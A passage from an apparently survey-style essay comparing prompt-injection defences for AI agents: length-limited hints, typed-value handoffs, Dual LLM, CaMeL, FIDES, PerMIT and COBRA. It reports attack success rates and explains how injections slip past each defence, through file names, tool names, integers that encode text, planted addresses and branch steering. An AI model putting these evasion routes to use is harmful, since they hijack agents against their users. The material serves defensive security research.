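The case for a length limit depends on attackers needing long texts to defeat the latest models. Hu and colleagues say they have observed this, and the budget test gives it some support. But in their main experiment, the two injections that hijacked the undefended GPT-5.2 agent in 97.0% of cases were each shorter than 140 characters. Either would have fitted within the 200-character budget they used for AgentDojo.

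The difference seems to come partly from how the text reached the model. The undefended agent read the injection as part of a report it had been told to work on. In Twin Agent, a detector screens the text first, and the execution phase reads it along with a warning. The low attack rates may therefore result as much from these protections as from the limit on length.

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, and newer models generally resist injections better. Developers report this in system cards, the safety documents they publish with their models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker's chance of success against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The chance within 15 attempts was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6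 Sol. According to TechFeed, the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and the control of on-screen programs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports more recent figures from OpenAI. In the October 2026 results, the model withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of injections in outside content. The second kind is the relevant one here, and about 2.9% of those injections succeeded. This rate cannot be ranked against Anthropic's figures, which come from a different test, because the attacks and the way of counting attempts may differ.

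Gray Swan's independent testing provides the figures for Google's models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. The weakest model in the comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, failed 94.3% of the time. A developer who uses a weak model in the execution phase therefore cannot assume it has the resistance that Hu and colleagues rely on.

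Resistance also varies with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated programs through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Even in coding, an adaptive attack tool succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.8, on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to a separate VentureBeat report.

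None of these percentages is broken down by injection length. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. That fits Hu and colleagues' observation, but attackers who face no length limit have little reason to be brief. A direct test would try injections of different lengths on the same models, searching equally hard for the best attack at each length. Hu and colleagues' budget test comes closest, using one model and two simple goals.

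Injection benchmarks also generally count an attack as successful only when the model does something the attacker asked for, so they do not measure resistance to false findings.

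## The view that only numbers and fixed choices should cross

Twin Agent relies on a detector and on the execution phase itself to resist hostile hints, and both sometimes fail. Jacob and colleagues propose a defence that needs neither. Their analysis phase may pass on only integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, so the execution phase receives no free text from it.

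Values of these kinds are called *typed values*, and the design is called type-directed privilege separation. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) first described it in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*. Their May 2026 revision has a more elaborate bug-fixing agent.

### Why a typed value cannot state an instruction

An instruction needs words, or notation that the reader will take for words. If the analysis phase puts the number 42 in a field for line numbers, the execution phase learns where to look. The number cannot also convey a request for a new file, because the developer fixed the field's meaning before the attacker wrote anything. The same holds for decimal numbers and for yes-or-no answers, which are equivalent to a 1 or a 0. A choice from a list does consist of words, but the developer wrote all of them, and the attacker can only influence which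 option the analysis phase picks.

This argument holds even if the attacker controls the analysis phase completely. A hijacked phase can still return any permitted value, including a wrong one, but Jacob and colleagues do not count that as prompt injection.

A developer therefore has to check that every item on a list would be acceptable if a stranger chose it. A list of bug categories easily passes this check, but a list of actions might not, because choosing "delete the account" from a menu has the same effect as writing it.

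The restriction applies only to what the analysis phase sends to the execution phase. Jacob and colleagues let the execution phase send anything in the other direction, reasoning that the analysis phase cannot act on it. But they also let the analysis phase fill opaque references, which the system may later insert into an outgoing message. If the execution phase had shared a secret, a hijacked analysis phase could hide it in that text. Their calendar agent avoids this problem because its analysis phase never sees the user's calendar.

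### How software enforces the types

Jacob and colleagues enforce the types with structured output, a feature of many model services that makes a reply follow a schema listing the permitted fields and their types. One way to enforce a schema is constrained decoding. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The software removes each token that would break the schema before the next token is chosen. In a yes-or-no field, only the tokens that spell one of the two answers remain, so an injection can change which answer the model gives but cannot make it give a third.

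Software can also check the answer afterwards, for example against a pattern that accepts only a number, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest. In both cases the check is mechanical, like the table of valid requests in OpenSSH, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

A structured format is not enough to make a handoff typed. Cheng and Tsao's JSON summaries, for example, have free-text fields that can hold the attacker's prose. *SPA* (2026) describes a quarantined model whose replies must match a schema the planning model wrote for that step. This check ensures that the fields are arranged correctly, but a reply can still carry a sentence if any field accepts free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this distinction for a medical chatbot by requiring that the summary of a patient's symptoms contain no open-ended text answers.

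### Results for three agents

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary and a typed version of three agents. The table includes both versions of their bug-fixing test.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
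| Bug fixing (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (2026 revision), GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The typed agents could not have received the attackers' requests as text, so the zeros mainly confirm that the software worked as intended. The completion rates are more informative because they show how much less often the agents completed each task without the prose.

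### Product reviews as two numbers

The shopping agent searches a simulated store called WebShop for a product that matches the user's request, then buys it. The attacker is a reviewer who wants to stop the agent from buying a competitor's product. Jacob and colleagues added an injection to one review of each target product, urging the agent to leave the page. They ran 500 shopping requests five times each. They counted an attack as successful if the agent chose the target in at least three runs without the injection, but visited its page and bought something else in at least three runs with it.

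In the typed version, an analysis phase reads each review separately and returns two integers, one for how much the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The execution phase receives the median of each rating and the number of reviews.

The median limits one reviewer's influence but does not remove it. Suppose three reviews give a product support ratings of 3, 7 and 9. If an attacker adds a review that scores 0, the median falls from 7 to 5. An attacker who writes most of the reviews controls the median, but Jacob and colleagues assume this will not happen. Writing most of the reviews is easier for a new product that has only one or two, which is presumably why the execution phase needs to know how many there are.

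The completion rate is weak evidence of whether two numbers can adequately replace a review. WebShop had no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues generated them with GPT-4o. WebShop rewards the agent for buying a product with the right attributes and price, which an agent could do without consulting the reviews. A fairer test would use requests that depend on the reviews, such as a request for a kettle whose handle stays cool.

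The execution phase still reads the rest of the product page. In a marketplace where anyone can sell, the product's description is as untrusted as its reviews, and an injection in the description would reach the execution phase directly.

This shopping agent follows what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the map-reduce pattern. In the "map" step, a separate model without dangerous tools processes each untrusted document. The "reduce" step then combines the results, using either ordinary software that tolerates a few corrupted inputs or a model with tools. If it uses a model with tools, the system must restrict the results to values that cannot contain an injection.

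Their example is an agent that finds the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and outputs yes or no to indicate whether it is an invoice. The reducing agent then sends the matching files. A hostile file may be sent to accounts if it passes as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same result by submitting a fake invoice. The file cannot make the agent search for other files or change the recipient.

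Processing each file separately adds a protection that types alone do not. If one model read all the files and returned a list of yes-or-no answers, a single hostile file could change the answers for every other file. With one model per file, it can change only its own answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same argument about job applications, where an injected résumé can raise its own score but not lower a rival's.

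### A calendar agent and its opaque descriptions

The calendar agent exchanges emails with another person to arrange a meeting. Jacob and colleagues generated calendars for 100 pairs of imaginary people and put a secret code in each event's description. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's whole calendar. The ordinary agent revealed the code in 63 of the 100 cases.

In the typed version, the analysis phase reads the emails and returns a list of proposed times, each chosen from the week's hourly slots. The execution phase compares them with the user's calendar, then accepts one or proposes others. The meeting's topic and video link must be text, so the analysis phase stores them in an opaque reference, which the system fills in when it saves the calendar entry.

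Typed values suit this task unusually well because almost all of the agent's decisions depend on times. The completion rates differ by one case in 100, which could easily be due to chance.

The protection may weaken over several meetings. Once the system saves an attacker's description, that text becomes part of the user's calendar, which the execution phase is allowed to read. If the agent loads the calendar's descriptions during a later negotiation, it will receive the text as trusted data, even though the text originally crossed as an opaque reference. To prevent this, the calendar would need to record that the description came from outside. Jacob and colleagues' test would not reveal this problem because it treats each negotiation separately.

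The test also does not measure what the agent reveals through its ordinary replies. Someone who keeps proposing times can gradually learn when the user is busy. Any scheduling assistant reveals some of this information, and the types do not limit how much.

### What the bug-fixing agent passes on

In the first version, the handoff contained only a file number and a list of line numbers. Trusted software checked these against the schema and added the developer's settings, such as the largest permitted change and the command for running the tests. The execution phase then looked up the file and focused on the lines around those numbers. Its prompt only advised this focus, so it could still edit elsewhere if the repair required it.

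This was too little information for many repairs. The share of bugs fixed fell from 49.7% to 14.6%, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the loss of the report's description. A line number shows where the code is wrong but not what it should do instead.

The 2026 revision passes on a fuller description, still without prose.

| Field | Permitted values | What it tells the execution phase |
|---|---|---|
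| Bug category | One of 52 | What kind of fault to look for |
| Fix scope | One of 3 | How extensive the repair should be |
| File, for each code region | An index in the project's list of files | Which file to open |
| Lines, for each code region | Integers | Which part of the file to read |
| Role, for each code region | One of 8 | How this code relates to the bug |

The revised design also has a planner, which drafts three repair plans, and a judge, which picks one and returns only its index. A hijacked judge can at most pick the worst of the three. This is safe only if the planner works from typed values and has not read the report. Otherwise, the judge could pick a plan that the attacker helped to write.

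With this design, GPT-5.2 fixed 45.0% of the 180 bugs, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary agent. That is 42 fewer bugs, a loss of about a third. With the first version, the loss was about 70%. The richer handoff probably explains part of the improvement, but Jacob and colleagues also changed the model and the set of bugs, so it is unclear how much.

A loss this large is a serious objection to the design, especially since Twin Agent matched its undefended agent with hints of at most 100 characters. Hu and colleagues also object that developers have to design a new set of fields by hand for every kind of task, and Jacob and colleagues concede that finding a suitable set can be difficult. The 52 categories cover faults that the developers foresaw, and any other bug has to cross as an approximation.

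### Letting the agent choose the question

A more flexible design lets the execution phase ask its own questions and choose a type for each answer. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to agents that browse the web. The system replaces comments, reviews and other untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a placeholder and specify whether the answer should be a yes or no, an integer, a decimal number, a date or a choice from a list. The system rejects any answer that does not match the specified type.

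They tested this on ten websites they had built, with ten tasks on each. Half the tasks required information from untrusted text. Three recent models completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it, but the typical cost per task rose by 5% to 84%. In a separate test, strengthened versions of existing web attacks all failed.

The result partly answers Hu and colleagues' objection, since nobody had to design a handoff for each task. It applies most clearly to tasks whose answers fit a type, such as the amount the user sent to someone on Tuesday. On a more realistic copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agents completed slightly fewer tasks. They recovered the difference when Nikolić and colleagues allowed text answers that the user had approved. The guarantee also assumes the site's owner is honest and has correctly labelled the untrusted parts of each page.

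FIDES, a system from Microsoft, combines typed answers with a record of where each piece of data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES might handle a request to check three emails and create a calendar event if one proposes a meeting.

1. The system fetches the emails and labels their contents as untrusted. It stores them in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
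2. The planning model has a quarantined model read the variable and answer whether there is a meeting request, with only yes or no allowed.
3. The planning model reads the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details into a second variable.
4. The planning model passes the second variable to the calendar tool without reading the details.

The example uses both kinds of handoff. The yes or no is a typed value that the planning model reads, while the details are structured text that it never receives. An attacker can still cause a false meeting or choose its participants, but cannot make the planning model switch to another task.

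FIDES attaches the type of each answer to its security label. If the planning model reads untrusted text, the label on its whole conversation changes, and a policy can then block consequential tool calls. The policy may make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, because the untrusted source has contributed only one bit of information. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry, with a yes-or-no answer lowest, then a choice from a fixed list, then free text.

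They say a yes or no is "unlikely" to lead to an injection, which is more cautious than Jacob and colleagues' statement that injection through these types is impossible. Another of their examples seems to justify this caution. In it, the quarantined model chooses whether the agent will next schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email. An attacker who controls that choice can make the agent forward an email without any instruction crossing. To prevent this, the developer would have to leave forwarding off the list or control the recipients separately. FIDES can control recipients with a policy that allows a message only if every recipient has permission to read its contents.

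Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After correcting the benchmark's scoring errors, they counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies and none against FIDES with them. They left out constrained decoding, which they considered unnecessary for most of AgentDojo's tasks, so the test is not evidence for typed values. They classified only about a fifth of the tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on untrusted content, and a typed answer would help most in those tasks.

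The policies reduced the share of tasks completed. Without attacks, FIDES with its policies completed 41.0% to 59.0% of tasks in the four AgentDojo environments, compared with 70.0% to 98.8% for the basic agent without policies. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, narrowed the gap because it made better use of the variables.

### How text can return

Restricting each field to numbers and fixed choices does not guarantee that attacker-written text stays out of the execution phase, because a permitted value can still lead to that text.

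In Jacob and colleagues' design, for example, the system replaces a file index with the file's path before the execution phase starts. The path is text chosen by whoever added the file to the project. A stranger who files a bug report cannot normally add files, but an outside contributor might have done so months earlier. On most systems, a file name can have 255 characters, which is longer than any hint Twin Agent allows.

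The execution phase then opens the file, so a hijacked analysis phase can choose which part of the project the execution phase reads. It can choose a comment or a sample document that contains an old injection, even though the numbers it passes contain no instructions themselves. The design is secure against hostile bug reports only if everything in the project is trustworthy or the system restricts the index to files that trusted people wrote.

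A similar problem arises if software builds the list of choices while the agent is running. Suppose an agent has to pick the user who reported a problem from a list of the site's current usernames. Any name it picks from the list will pass the check, but a user may have registered a name that reads as an instruction. Jacob and colleagues prevent this by requiring the developer to specify the choices in advance. A system that needs changing lists could give the execution phase a number for each user and reveal the name only to the tool.

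Short identifiers are a harder case because a programming agent often needs the real names. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, for example, would allow 30-character names for methods, the operations that outside code offers. They claim only that an injection is unlikely to survive. These names are still free text because no developer approved the possible names in advance.

The limit applies to each item separately, as it does for Twin Agent's hints, so a description of 50 methods could contain 1,500 characters of names. Lee and colleagues' attacker defeated their defence mostly by moving the instruction into a tool's name, so there is reason to doubt that keeping text short is enough. Under Jacob and colleagues' rule, the execution phase would see only labels such as "method 1", with a category from a fixed list, and software would insert the real names into the finished code. This would be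 safer, but it would make the code harder for the agent to write and check.

### Do fewer bits make a handoff safer?

It is tempting to explain the safety of typed values by how little information they carry. The arithmetic does not support this. Suppose that a project has 4,096 files of up to 2,048 lines each, and that each code region in the handoff consists of a file index, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles. The maximum capacity of one region is then

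log₂ 4,096 + log₂ 2,048 + log₂ 2,048 + log₂ 8 = 12 + 11 + 11 + 3 = 37 bits

The bug category and the fix scope add about seven bits for the whole handoff. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, so 100 characters of arbitrary text can carry 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits, roughly the capacity of 18 regions.

Ordinary English uses much less of that capacity, because each letter is partly predictable from those before it. The usual estimates are 1 to 1.5 bits per character, so a 100-character hint in plain English contains about 100 to 150 bits. Three or four code regions could carry as much. If capacity determined the danger, a typed handoff with five regions would be no safer than one of Twin Agent's hints.

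The execution phase reads an English hint as language, so the hint can mean anything language can express, whereas it uses a file index only to find a file. The index's bits could carry an instruction only if the execution phase decoded them into words, and the attacker has no text in which to ask it to do that.

A model might decode numbers into text unprompted if they looked enough like a code. Computers store letters as numbers, and a language model can recognise a long series of integers between 97 and 122 as lower-case text. These integers are also valid line numbers, so a list of 100 line numbers could spell a 100-character message. The 2025 description of the handoff doesn't limit the list's length. The revision caps the length of lists to prevent such "decoding attacks".

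A single integer needs a limit too. A compromised analysis phase could encode 100 characters of plain text as an integer of about 240 digits, which would pass a check that only requires an integer. Restricting integers to 64 bits still leaves room for eight characters. A limit based on the task is better. For example, software can reject a line number greater than the number of lines in the file.

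Developers can also make a list of line numbers harder to read as text without shortening it much. If software removes duplicates and sorts the rest, the letters of a hidden message come out in alphabetical order, each at most once. The list can still carry a lot of information, but it no longer resembles a sentence.

Capacity is a better measure of how much data an agent can leak. Costa and colleagues note that low-capacity outputs are less useful both for stealing information and for delivering injections. When information leaves the system, the attacker decodes it and can choose the code in advance, so every additional bit helps the attacker.

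Capacity does not measure the harm a typed value can do when the execution phase uses it as intended, since a single yes can be enough to send an invoice or create a meeting.

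## The view that the execution phase should read nothing untrusted

Typed values keep an attacker's sentences out of the execution phase, but the attacker can still influence the numbers and choices that phase reads before acting. Stricter designs have the execution phase choose its actions without reading any of the analysis. Its tools may still receive untrusted text that the model directing them doesn't see.

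Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of an office assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss shows how these designs differ.

### Settling the plan first

In *plan-then-execute*, a model turns the request into a fixed list of tool calls before the agent opens anything untrusted. If the request is to email today's calendar to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. The plan leaves the email's body blank until the agent has read the calendar. If a calendar entry contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the agent doesn't follow it, because the plan contains no such call.

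Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that a program can take only the steps its author laid down. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, adds that because the whole plan exists in advance, software can check it against security rules before running any of it.

An injection can still change the message body, because a model has to read the calendar to write it. The recipient is safe only because the plan already contains the address. If the agent had to find the address in an old message, the plan would leave both the address and the body to be filled in later, and an attacker could try to control both.

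The plan is also only as trustworthy as the request. If the user pastes text from an attacker's website into the request, the planning model reads it as part of the user's instructions.

### Results that the acting model cannot read

Willison's Dual LLM pattern keeps the calendar away from the privileged model throughout the task. It would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model asks for today's calendar. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and tells the privileged model only the name.
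2. The privileged model asks for VAR1 to be formatted as a schedule. The controller gives the calendar's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model calls the email tool with the boss's address and VAR2 as the body.
4. The controller replaces the name VAR2 with the text it stands for and sends the email.

VAR1 and VAR2 are opaque references. The privileged model can decide each step as it goes, because nothing it reads between steps comes from the attacker.

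A hijacked quarantined model can still write a false schedule, and the controller will deliver it without reading it. Willison also worried that such text could persuade the people who read it to follow a link that leaks data or to paste private information into a website. He would let assistants show only links that match an approved list.

A more serious weakness is that an attacker can change who receives a document. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses an example from Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduced CaMeL. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model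 then sends the document to that address without having read the notes. Willison had not noticed this flaw in his own design.

### A program that records where its values came from

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a purpose-built interpreter runs it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this general approach *code-then-execute*. If the boss's address were in a note, the program might look like this:

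```
events  = read_calendar("today")
body    = quarantined_model("Format as a schedule", events)
note    = find_note("boss")
address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", note)
send_email(to=address, body=body)
```

The interpreter tracks which values each result came from, for example that `body` depends on the calendar and `address` on the note. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that record a value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy.

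A policy might always allow the agent to read the calendar, but allow email only to recipients the user already trusts. If an attacker had planted an address in the note, the interpreter would stop and ask the user to approve it. As in FIDES, a policy can also restrict who may receive a private document.

| Design | Injection adds a new action | Injection changes the email's body | Injection changes an address found in untrusted text |
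|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Dual LLM | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| CaMeL with policies | Blocked | Possible | Blocked unless the policy or the user approves the address |

The body remains exposed because a policy can check the text's source and destination, but not whether it is true. If a stranger's invitation adds a false meeting to the calendar, the boss will receive a schedule that includes it.

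Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges as a limitation. The paper warns that users who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them. Willison is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds them difficult himself.

### CaMeL's results

The CaMeL paper claims that the design "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Two injections succeeded in its tests, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain both in *The LLMbda Calculus*. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. The CaMeL paper excludes this case from the attacks it aims to stop. The other was a scoring error. The agent quoted a hotel review containing the injection, and the benchmark counted the matching words as a successful attack.

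Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL, with and without its policies, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They had built a competing system, so the test is not neutral. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without attacks, then paired the tasks with nine injections. Some attack runs did not finish, and the table excludes them.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
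|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half and prevented very few attacks. With so few successes, the difference between five successful attacks and none could be chance. But this result reflects the attacks more than the policies. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and injection, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was enough to stop it. In the other 47, the planned tool calls could have carried out the attack, yet only three of 282 runs without policies ended in a successful attack. AgentDojo's injections mostly tell an agent to do something, which may be a poor way to make a quarantined model return a particular false address.

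The other two successes show how a plan can give an attacker control. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction named. The attacker could therefore choose the agent's actions through the file's text, without changing the program.

*MetaPermit* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about CaMeL's low attack rates. In its tests with the model MiniMax-M2.7, 5,581 attacks failed in runs where the agent also failed the user's task. In 4,706 of these runs, the agent made at most two tool calls, often just returning the emails or bills it had found, so the attack had little chance to succeed.

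Some of these failures may come from missing documentation. CaMeL's program has to extract values from a tool's output before any privileged model has seen what that output looks like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems of several agents. The agents needed every tool to include a description of its output format before they could do reasonably well. The paper describes adding these as a modest, one-time job.

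Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. For example, CaMeL updates a variable's tags when the program assigns it a new value. If the program skips the assignment because of a secret, the variable keeps its public tag even though its value can reveal the secret. An attacker who cannot influence the program would struggle to exploit this, but CaMeL's guarantee still depends on details that nobody has proved correct.

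### Keeping the text away from every model

CaMeL still has a quarantined model that reads the attacker's text. In *Execute-Only Agents*, Tiwari and Williams (2026) propose removing that quarantined model. The agent's model writes a script from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and tests it on invented data. The script then runs on the real data in a sandbox, and none of its output returns to the model.

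For the schedule, ordinary code would read the calendar, sort the entries and email them. A malicious entry would still appear in the email, but it could not make a model rewrite the other entries. If the script has to search a note for the recipient's address, the address is no better protected than in the Dual LLM pattern, because the script has full access to the tools and the design doesn't check where an address came from.

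Tiwari and Williams classified AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand. They judged that a script could complete 20 of them using only the tool descriptions, and another 56 if it could infer the format of the data, such as how dates appear in an email. The remaining 21 needed a model to read the text, for example to summarise it.

These are estimates of what a script could do, and Tiwari and Williams have not yet tested the design on the tasks or against attacks. The estimate for the 56 tasks is doubtful, because people write dates and addresses in many ways and the model never sees the real text that made its script fail.

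### PerMIT and the exact text on the screen

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies opaque references to an agent's long-term memory. An injection stored in memory can take effect in a later conversation, long after the agent read the page it came from. PerMIT therefore treats everything in memory as untrusted unless the user typed or approved it.

Suppose the agent saved the boss's address from an email last month. When it looks up the address, it receives an opaque handle. It can pass the handle to the email tool, but a confirmation gate first shows the exact address, its source and the user's original instruction to a person or another model, who accepts or rejects the address. The agent can also ask for approval to read a stored text, then change its plan based on what it reads.

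Jiang and colleagues prove two properties and have checked the core of the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. One is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the gate approved for that tool. The other compares two runs with the same user input and the same random choices, but different untrusted content:

display(run 1) = display(run 2) ⟹ behaviour(run 1) = behaviour(run 2)

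Here "display" means everything the gate showed and every decision made there. If two runs have the same display, the agent acts identically in both, so untrusted content can influence the agent only through what appears at the gate.

Security then depends on whoever operates the gate. If a model operates it, that model has to read and judge the attacker's text, much like the detector in Twin Agent. An approval also remains valid for the same value and tool, whatever the later task. If the user once approves a stranger's address so the agent can answer a harmless question, the agent can later email something more sensitive to that address without another approval.

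Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant memory attacks, using four models. With no defence, up to 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and type of memory. When the gate accepted everything, no attacks succeeded against two of the models, and 10% succeeded against the other two. When a model operated the gate, no attacks succeeded against any of the four.

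All the reported rates are multiples of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 attacks per setting. If so, the gate's decisions accounted for a difference of only two attacks for each of the two affected models. With that few attacks, zero successes could also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge they have not searched for attacks tailored to the models at the gate.

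### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent often cannot know what to do until it has read something. A shopping agent may reach a checkout page that requires it to log in, then need a code that arrives by email. The problem is worse for the bug-fixing agent, which cannot write the edit without information from the report.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this objection. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to change its plan partway through and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. The benchmark pairs these tasks with injections to make 560 attack cases. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any tasks, and no attacks succeeded.

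The result shows that CaMeL cannot do this kind of task, but not how common such tasks are. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan would fail. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out the approvals CaMeL relies on. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. Costa and colleagues put the share at about a fifth, so the estimate depends partly on what counts as a change of plan. Neither figure measures how often real users ask for such tasks.

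### Writing the branches in advance

One reply is to make the original plan cover every likely turn of events. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and click on them. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it writes a program with many conditional branches. A quarantined model describes the screen, and a second check determines whether, for example, a cookie notice is visible. The yes-or-no result selects a branch of the plan.

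These plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. The agent solved 31 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, and 62 when allowed five attempts. These results are evidence that planning models can anticipate much of what happens on a screen, though the first attempt usually failed.

An attacker can choose which of the plan's branches the program follows, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The quarantined model labels it as one, the program follows its branch for closing cookie notices, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Every step was in the plan, and no instruction from the attacker reached the planning model. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and using a second model to confirm, but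 versions of the attack got past both checks.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on tasks designed to expose it. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a Dual LLM agent, so fixing the plan in advance gave almost no protection.

Their own system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees the screen, such as which sites it may contact and what values it may send. Separate software checks outgoing web requests and tool calls against those limits. None of 199 attacks succeeded, and COBRA completed 97% as many tasks as the Dual LLM agent when there was no attack. But an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point, so one that steered the agent into a bad choice within those limits would not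 count.

The limits also have to be specific. In another test, COBRA was given only the list of websites the agent could use, and all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. It blocked all 14 when given a description of each site's operations. Even then, software can check only what appears in the request. If the user will pay at most $50 and the checkout request contains an item number but no price, COBRA has to rely on the price on the screen, which an attacker may have faked.

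Strong models still complete fewer tasks when they plan blind. Given five attempts at each of 361 computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 as an ordinary agent and 140 when it filled both roles in COBRA.

### Changing the plan, or approving what the agent read

*Kaer* (2026) argues that a plan covering every possible course of events becomes either too complex to analyse or so permissive that it invites injection. The paper instead proposes letting the planner repair the plan during the task. The agent that ran a failed step may be the only source of information about why the step failed, but that agent may also be malicious. *Kaer* therefore restricts the feedback to a small type and limits the repairs that the planner can make.

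Whether the plan changes then depends on a typed value. Suppose the email tool reports that the boss's address does not exist, and the permitted repair is to look for another one. An attacker who can fake that report cannot write the new step but can make the planner take it, and may have planted an address for the planner to find.

DRIFT, one of the defences Li and colleagues tested, also starts with a plan but lets a validating model approve departures from it. With GPT-4o and no attacks, DRIFT completed 30.0% of the AgentDyn tasks, while CaMeL completed none and the undefended agent completed considerably more. Only 0.8% of attacks on DRIFT succeeded, but these were standard attacks that did not target the validator. DRIFT and AgentDyn also share several authors.

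Garby and colleagues' system, Randori, keeps the plan fixed but lets the program *endorse* an untrusted value, marking it as acceptable for an action that would normally require a trusted one. The planning model has to write each endorsement before it sees any real data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models.

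Both successes involved the same task. The user asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. To pay the bill, the program had to endorse whatever the file contained. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but could no longer make the payment the user wanted.

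## The view that the execution phase will sometimes be misled, so its actions must be limited

Randori's two failures came from a task that required the agent to act on text an attacker could change. Attackers will sometimes deceive an agent that does such work, so some designers focus on limiting what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for this approach by comparing injection to social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a person into giving away money, information or access.

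### The employee who can issue refunds

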